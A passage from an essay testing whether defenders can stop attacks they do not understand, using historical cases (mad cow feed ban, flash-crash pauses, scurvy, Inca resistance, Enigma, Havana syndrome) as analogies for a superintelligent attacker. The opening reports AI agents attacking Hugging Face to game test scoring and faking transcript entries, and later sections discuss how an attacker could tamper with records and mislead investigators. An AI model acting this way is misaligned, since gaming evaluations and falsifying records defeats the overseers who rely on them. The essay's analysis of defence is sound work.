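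METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion in late August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had far better evidence about motive. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system.

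Even with these records, the agents' motive remained partly uncertain. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in information about the scoring and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Scoring information was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%, but METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully and found the two motives hard to separate. Hugging Face had chosen the right repairs without settling this question. The motive matters more for predicting where such agents might go next, since an agent looking for answers and one studying the scoring system might choose different targets.

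At least 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries, because the agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. The false entries METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR acknowledges that successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. It also doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12. It relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, mostly a model that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that this model was lying, but couldn't rule it out.

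The investigators' biggest advantage was that the agents wrote down much of their reasoning in something close to English. A superintelligence might not reason in words at all, or it might write a false account for investigators to find. Hugging Face's first reconstruction is more relevant to that case because it used records of what the agents did to the company's computers, not their private reasoning. Any attacker has to do something to the computers, however it thinks. But an attacker that controls the computers may be able to change those records, as the early version of Stuxnet did with the sensor readings at Natanz.

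### Attacks missing from the record

People noticed all of these attacks and flaws, and explained most of them. Unnoticed attacks don't appear in any count, so the record can't show what share of all attacks people can explain.

Investigators can estimate some of what they miss, in much the same way that biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two teams independently search the same network for a year. The first finds 20 intrusions and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's intrusions, so it probably finds about half of all intrusions, which would put the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so they probably both missed about five.

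The estimate assumes that both teams had a fair chance of finding each intrusion. Another 100 intrusions that left no trace either team could read would not change the two lists, so the estimate would still be 30. An attack designed to be beyond human understanding would probably be among these hidden intrusions, as would any early use of Meltdown.

Fewer attacks would stay hidden if defenders made failed attempts more visible. Crash reports from phones that BLASTPASS had failed to take over helped Beer work out how it navigated their memory. Memory tags and forbidden zones should produce more of these reports because they turn many silent errors into crashes. These defenses would reveal much less about an attacker who could practise in private until the attack worked on the first real attempt.

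## Historical harms fought before anyone understood them

Investigators eventually explained most of the computer attacks that people noticed, so those attacks are a poor test of what defenders can do without an explanation. Some older harms are a better test because people had to act decades before anyone understood them. According to the pessimistic argument, defenders who don't know an attack's mechanism can't name its class (step b), and without the class they can't harden the right channel (step c). The six historical cases below are analogies chosen to test those two steps. They aren't a random sample, so they can show that a step sometimes holds or fails, but not how often. None involves a superintelligence, and two involve no attacker.

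### Cattle feed and mad cow disease

In November 1986, pathologists at a British government laboratory identified a new disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). The animals became nervous, stumbled and died, and their brains were full of microscopic holes. Nobody knew what caused the disease or whether people could catch it. It resembled scrapie, a disease of sheep, but scientists hadn't agreed on the cause of scrapie either. The US public health agency, the CDC, now attributes BSE to a prion, a misfolded form of a protein that animals and people normally have. The biologist Stanley Prusiner had proposed in 1982 that a protein alone could be infectious, but some scientists still objected when he won a Nobel Prize for the idea in 1997.

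John Wilesmith, a government epidemiologist, looked for something all the affected farms had in common. Some had no sheep, and some hadn't used the pesticides or vaccines that people suspected. The common factor seemed to be feed containing meat-and-bone meal, a powder made from the remains of slaughtered animals. By the end of 1987, Wilesmith had concluded that this feed was spreading the disease. From July 18, 1988, the government banned feeding protein from ruminants, such as cattle and sheep, to other ruminants.

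Cases kept rising for years. Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament, gives the confirmed cases in Great Britain:

| Year | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 2,184 |
| 1989 | 7,137 |
| 1990 | 14,181 |
| 1991 | 25,032 |
| 1992 | 36,682 |
| 1993 | 34,370 |
| 1994 | 23,945 |
| 1995 | 14,302 |
| 1996 | 8,016 |
| 1997 | 4,312 |

An infected cow usually seemed healthy for about five years, so most of the cows that fell ill in 1992 had eaten infected feed before the ban. Cases had risen almost seventeenfold in the four years to 1992, and anyone who judged the ban by these totals would have thought that officials were wrong about how the disease spread.

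Counting only cattle born after the ban was at first misleading in the other direction, though it should have given a quicker answer. In Hansard (1992), the agriculture minister, John Gummer, reports just 16 BSE cases in these cattle by the end of January 1992 and says most of the animals had probably eaten feed left over from before the ban. But most infected animals born after July 1988 were still too young to show symptoms, and more than 40,000 cattle born after the ban eventually developed BSE.

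Contamination added to the problem of leftover feed. Mills could still put meat-and-bone meal into feed for pigs and poultry, and traces of it got into cattle feed made with the same machinery. Officials assumed that such small amounts wouldn't matter, but later experiments showed that a gram or less of infected brain could infect a cow. Knowing more about the mechanism would have helped, because the infectious dose determines how strict a ban has to be. In 1996 the government banned mammalian meat-and-bone meal from all farm animal feed.

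According to the CDC, the United Kingdom had 1,443 cases in 2000, 11 in 2010 and two in 2015. The British government's *Annual report to Parliament on the monitoring programme for transmissible spongiform encephalopathies* records one case of the classical disease in Great Britain in 2024 and two cases of an atypical form in 2025. The ban came too late for some people. By 1996 doctors had found a human form of the disease, probably caught from infected beef, and it has killed 178 people in Britain.

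Steps (b) and (c) were both false for BSE. Officials grouped the cases by what the cattle had eaten and then banned that feed, without knowing what in it was making the cattle ill. Wilesmith suspected that the disease came from sheep with scrapie, which a public inquiry later thought unlikely, but the ban covered the remains of both sheep and cattle, so the origin made little difference.

### Trading pauses after the flash crash

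Financial regulators had much less time to study the flash crash. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares was already down more than 300 points when it lost about 600 more in five minutes. It regained most of those 600 points within the next 20 minutes. During the turmoil, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

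At first people suspected a typing error, hackers, or high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, soon reported that they had found no evidence of a typing error or hacking. Their staff didn't publish a full account until September 30, but the SEC had already approved new circuit breakers on June 10. These required exchanges to stop trading shares in any of the 500 or so largest companies for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes.

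This rule could help whichever suspected cause had started the fall, because prices could reach a penny only if trades kept going through before people had time to decide whether the shares were a bargain. Events that day also gave some evidence that a pause would help. An automatic safeguard in the futures market, where traders agree on prices for later delivery or settlement, had stopped trading in the main share-index contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover, although the pause may not have been the only reason.

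People argued about the cause for years. The September account blamed a mutual fund's program that had sold $4.1 billion of futures in about 20 minutes without regard to price, and said high-frequency trading had made the fall worse. The exchange where the fund had traded disputed this. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intent to cancel them. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but economists disagree about how much his orders mattered. If they mattered a lot, the crash was partly an attack, and the SEC had put a defence in place nearly five years before the public heard of the attacker.

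The new rule also caused problems. Its first pause, on June 16, 2010, followed mistaken trades that had doubled the price of Washington Post Company shares. On August 24, 2015, under a later version of the rules, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 funds and shares. Many funds were selling for far less than the shares they held were worth. Traders would normally have bought these funds and pushed their prices back up, but they couldn't easily value a fund while trading in it or in the shares it held kept stopping. A defence that reacts to fast price changes responds the same way to a malfunction and to real bad news, so it sometimes hinders the traders who would have corrected the price.

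### Lemons, limes and scurvy

Scurvy is a better case for the pessimists, because sailors had an effective defence and lost it. On long voyages their gums bled, old wounds reopened and many of them died. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six treatments on six pairs of sick sailors, and the pair given oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice across the fleet in 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared. Nobody knew then that the juice worked because it contained vitamin C, which scientists identified only in 1932.

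Many doctors thought the acid in citrus juice prevented scurvy. From about 1860 the Royal Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Limes are at least as acidic, so the change seemed harmless. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London tested both juices on animals and found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective against scurvy as fresh lemon juice. The preserved lime juice that ships carried was weaker still.

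An adult needs about 10 milligrams of vitamin C a day to prevent scurvy. The navy's original daily ration, three-quarters of an ounce of fresh lemon juice, contained roughly that much, which left little margin. The same amount of a juice a quarter as strong would supply about 2.5 milligrams.

For some years nobody noticed the difference, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors usually reached fresh food before they fell ill. Then in 1875 the navy sent two ships to the Arctic under George Nares. Scurvy disabled many of the men on sledge journeys, and the expedition came home a year early. An official inquiry blamed the decision to leave lime juice off the sledges, although the men had been drinking it on board all winter. Some doctors came to doubt that fruit juice worked against scurvy and blamed tainted meat instead. The senior doctor on Robert Scott's first Antarctic expedition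 still blamed meat when scurvy broke out in 1902.

Step (b) caused the trouble here. The navy had a defence that worked but didn't know why it worked, so it grouped lemons with limes because both were sour. A bank could make the same mistake by letting clerks confirm payments by email instead of calling the customer back. Both methods look like confirmation, but a fraudster who has broken into the customer's email account can answer the email.

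The navy could have avoided its mistake without knowing about vitamin C. If its surgeons had repeated Lind's trial with the new limes, they would probably have seen the difference within weeks. Defenders who don't know why a defense works can still retest it whenever they change it. They have to test it under hard conditions, though, because short voyages made even a weak juice look effective.

### Cavalry on steep ground

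In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in what is now Peru, and killed thousands of his followers. The Incas had never seen horses, steel swords or guns. The Spaniards had few guns, and their riders did much more of the damage because on open ground they could outrun people on foot and strike down at them.

The Incas didn't know how to breed horses or make steel, but within four years of the Spanish invasion they had learned where cavalry was weak. When the Inca ruler Manco rebelled in 1536, his forces trapped columns of Spanish riders in mountain gorges and rolled boulders onto them. They dug pits and threw weighted cords that tangled the horses' legs. At Ollantaytambo, Manco's men held steep terraces and flooded the plain below, so the horses struggled and the riders retreated. Some defenders used captured swords and guns,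 and Manco rode a captured horse. This was class-level learning, since any rider has trouble on a steep slope or in a flooded field.

Manco still lost. His forces besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards in Cusco for about ten months but couldn't take the city. Another Inca army attacked Lima, on flat ground near the coast, where Spanish cavalry killed its commander. The Spaniards also had thousands of local allies who resented Inca rule, and reinforcements could reach them by sea. Many of Manco's soldiers were farmers who had to go home to plant their crops. He withdrew to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba, where he and his successors held out until 1572.

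The Incas understood the attack well and strengthened their defences where they could. These defences helped them survive for another 36 years but didn't save the empire, since they worked only in the mountains and left the plains open. Manco's defeat came mostly from causes he could understand, whereas people who compare AI to the conquest of the Aztecs usually emphasize how strange the invaders' weapons were.

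An epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, before Pizarro's invasion, and his sons then fought a civil war that left the empire divided. Historians often identify the epidemic as smallpox, but the evidence is thin and some doubt it. Smallpox certainly reached the Andes later in the century. One widely cited estimate is that Peru's native population fell from about nine million in 1520 to around 600,000 a century later, with disease as a major cause.

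Nobody could explain smallpox at the time, including the Spaniards, many of whom had become immune by catching it as children. In 1796, more than 250 years too late for Manco's people, the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that deliberately infecting someone with cowpox, a mild disease, protected them against smallpox. Scientists didn't discover viruses until the 1890s, so this is another case where defenders didn't need to understand the mechanism. Vaccination protected people against every outbreak of smallpox, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

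### Enigma and the cover stories

In the Second World War, the German navy radioed orders to its submarines, the U-boats, and encrypted them with the Enigma machine. From 1941 the British secretly read much of this traffic and used it to steer convoys away from U-boats and to find German supply ships.

German commanders noticed that something was wrong. In June 1941, soon after the battleship *Bismarck* sank, the British caught several supply ships sent to support German vessels in the Atlantic. In September a British submarine appeared at a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands where three U-boats had arranged to meet. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected that the British were reading his messages or that somebody was leaking information.

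The navy's communications service investigated and concluded that Enigma was safe, as did later inquiries. The common army version of the machine had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings, too many to try one by one. The codebreakers didn't have to try them all because they used captured documents, guessed words that were likely to appear in a message, and exploited the fact that the machine never encoded a letter as itself. The investigators also had other plausible explanations for each loss, such as radar, spies, or direction-finding, which located U-boats from their radio signals. Several of these were real causes of U-boat losses, which made it harder to see that codebreaking was another.

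The Allies worked hard to hide their codebreaking. In the Mediterranean, when a decoded message revealed the route of an Axis convoy, the British often sent a reconnaissance plane where the crews could see it. When warships or bombers arrived later, the crews blamed the plane. These cover stories disrupted step (b) by giving investigators a false class to put the attack in.

As a result, the Germans sometimes secured the wrong channel. In the summer of 1943, Allied aircraft were finding U-boats with a new kind of radar that the boats' radar-warning receiver couldn't detect, and the Allies often used decoded messages to decide where to search. The German navy believed that the aircraft were following the receiver's own faint signals, so it told crews to stop using the receiver.

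An earlier change helped the Germans much more. In February 1942 the navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a version of Enigma with a fourth wheel, partly because Dönitz was still uneasy about security, even though the inquiries had found nothing wrong with the old machine. Allied codebreakers lost access to almost all of this traffic for about ten months, until documents that British sailors had taken from a sinking U-boat helped them read it again. So the navy made the right channel more secure for a time while officially believing that it was already safe.

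The Allies had a similar leak. German codebreakers were reading the code that British, American and Canadian ships used for convoys, and the Allies replaced it only in June 1943, after decoded German messages had helped to show that it was insecure. The Allies could look for leaks by secretly reading German messages, whereas German investigators had to rely mainly on losses whose cause the Allies had disguised. Like most people, Dönitz didn't learn of the Allied codebreaking until the 1970s.

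### Havana syndrome

In late 2016, US diplomats in Havana began to report vertigo, severe headaches and other symptoms consistent with a head injury. Staff later reported similar incidents in other countries, including China and Russia. Unlike the German navy, which knew that it had an enemy, US officials still disagree ten years later about whether any of these "anomalous health incidents", as they call them, was an attack.

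One early response didn't depend on knowing the cause. In 2017, according to 14ymedio's *Revoked* (2026), the United States suspended consular services in Havana and drastically cut its staff there. Like the villagers' decision to leave the house with the radioactive source, this could protect people from something in Havana, but not from anything an attacker could take to another city.

Early medical studies of Havana Syndrome seemed to point to a new kind of injury. But the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023) notes that doctors and academics later criticized the studies' methods. Another difficulty is that symptoms varied among patients, and some patients were tested only long after they fell ill, as Lillis describes in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*. Officials have said that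 other causes explain the vast majority of cases, but in 2022 an intelligence panel thought that pulsed electromagnetic energy from an outside source could plausibly explain some of them.

The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) gives the judgments of seven parts of the US intelligence community. All seven agreed that the patients' symptoms were real. Five thought it very unlikely that a foreign actor was responsible. The sixth saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new weapon on a small number of people. The seventh saw a roughly even chance that such a weapon existed, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in these incidents. The sixth and seventh had low confidence in their views.

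The assessment also lists ways in which it could be wrong. A secret operation might have escaped detection, or the important symptoms might have been hidden among more common ones. Health officials would face the same problem of hidden symptoms if an attacker added a few cases to a common illness. The third possibility it lists is that the first incidents had natural causes and gave an adversary the idea of building a device to harass people.

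In the House Intelligence Committee's *Turner and Crawford Respond to Biden Administration Covering Up Truth* (2025), its chairman, Mike Turner, rejected the assessment as part of a cover-up. On June 11, 2026, the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, withdrew both the 2023 and the 2025 assessments. Lillis reports that the office alleged in a memo that they had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed other analyses and relied on an ethically flawed medical study. The withdrawal left no official answer, and it was unclear whether a new investigation would follow.

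In July, a month after the memo, the Pentagon announced that it had renamed the team that deals with the incidents and paid nearly $3 million in compensation, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon disburses Havana Syndrome compensation, rebrands team focused on ‘Directed Energy Bio-Effects’* (2026). The new name suggests that directed energy is the cause, but the announcement reports no finding that a directed-energy weapon has hurt anyone.

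Physical evidence hasn't settled the question either. Near the end of the Biden administration, the government secretly spent more than $10 million on a device that produces pulsed radio waves and contains Russian parts. Some officials thought it might resemble a weapon behind some of the injuries, but having the device doesn't show that anyone used one. According to the National Intelligence Council, most laboratory tests of radio signals had found no harmful effects, though a few recent tests had mixed early results.

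The three steps in the pessimistic argument don't quite fit this situation, because they all start from an attack that defenders know about. Officials can still do things that make sense whether or not there was an attack, such as paying for treatment and examining patients within hours. Hardening a channel is more difficult. Embassies could install detectors for radio waves, but the five sceptical agencies thought that if a foreign actor had caused a few of the cases, it had more likely used something familiar that these detectors would miss, such as a sound device or a chemical.

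### When the opponent watches the defence

After Britain banned the feed that spread BSE in July 1988, each new case helped officials find out what the ban had missed, because nobody was spreading the disease on purpose. A deliberate attacker could have read the order and put infected material into something it didn't cover. They could also have stopped for a few years, so that officials thought the ban had worked, and then started again.

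Although markets don't plan either, traders can plan around a rule. If they expect trading in a share to pause once its price has fallen by 10%, some may hurry to sell when it has fallen by 8% or 9%, which can push the price to the limit sooner. Regulators can see this in the trading records and adjust the rule. The Spaniards in Peru adapted too, by using local allies to fight on slopes where horses couldn't. In both cases, the other side could see what was happening and respond.

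The German investigators had a harder task than Wilesmith because the Allies were tampering with their evidence. Wilesmith's finding that every affected farm had used the same kind of feed was a real clue, but if a German officer found that a plane had flown over every lost convoy, the British might have arranged the flights to mislead him. A superintelligence could probably arrange such evidence much better, and it might know which tests the defenders would run.

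The Allies also had to fly extra missions to hide the channel, and they sometimes let a target go when they had no believable way to have found it. In 1943 the British worried that American attacks on U-boat refuelling points would give the secret away. An attacker who needs every success to look like luck or ordinary fighting can't do as much damage at once, so defenders benefit from being suspicious even if their inquiries keep reaching the wrong answer.

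Defenders can also make changes without waiting for an inquiry to succeed. A bank can replace its passwords, move staff between branches and check its customer records against an outside source on a fixed schedule, even when it suspects no one. The attacker then has to find a way back in and risks exposure each time. Adding a fourth wheel to the Enigma machine protected U-boat messages for about ten months, though a superintelligence might need far less time to recover from such a change.
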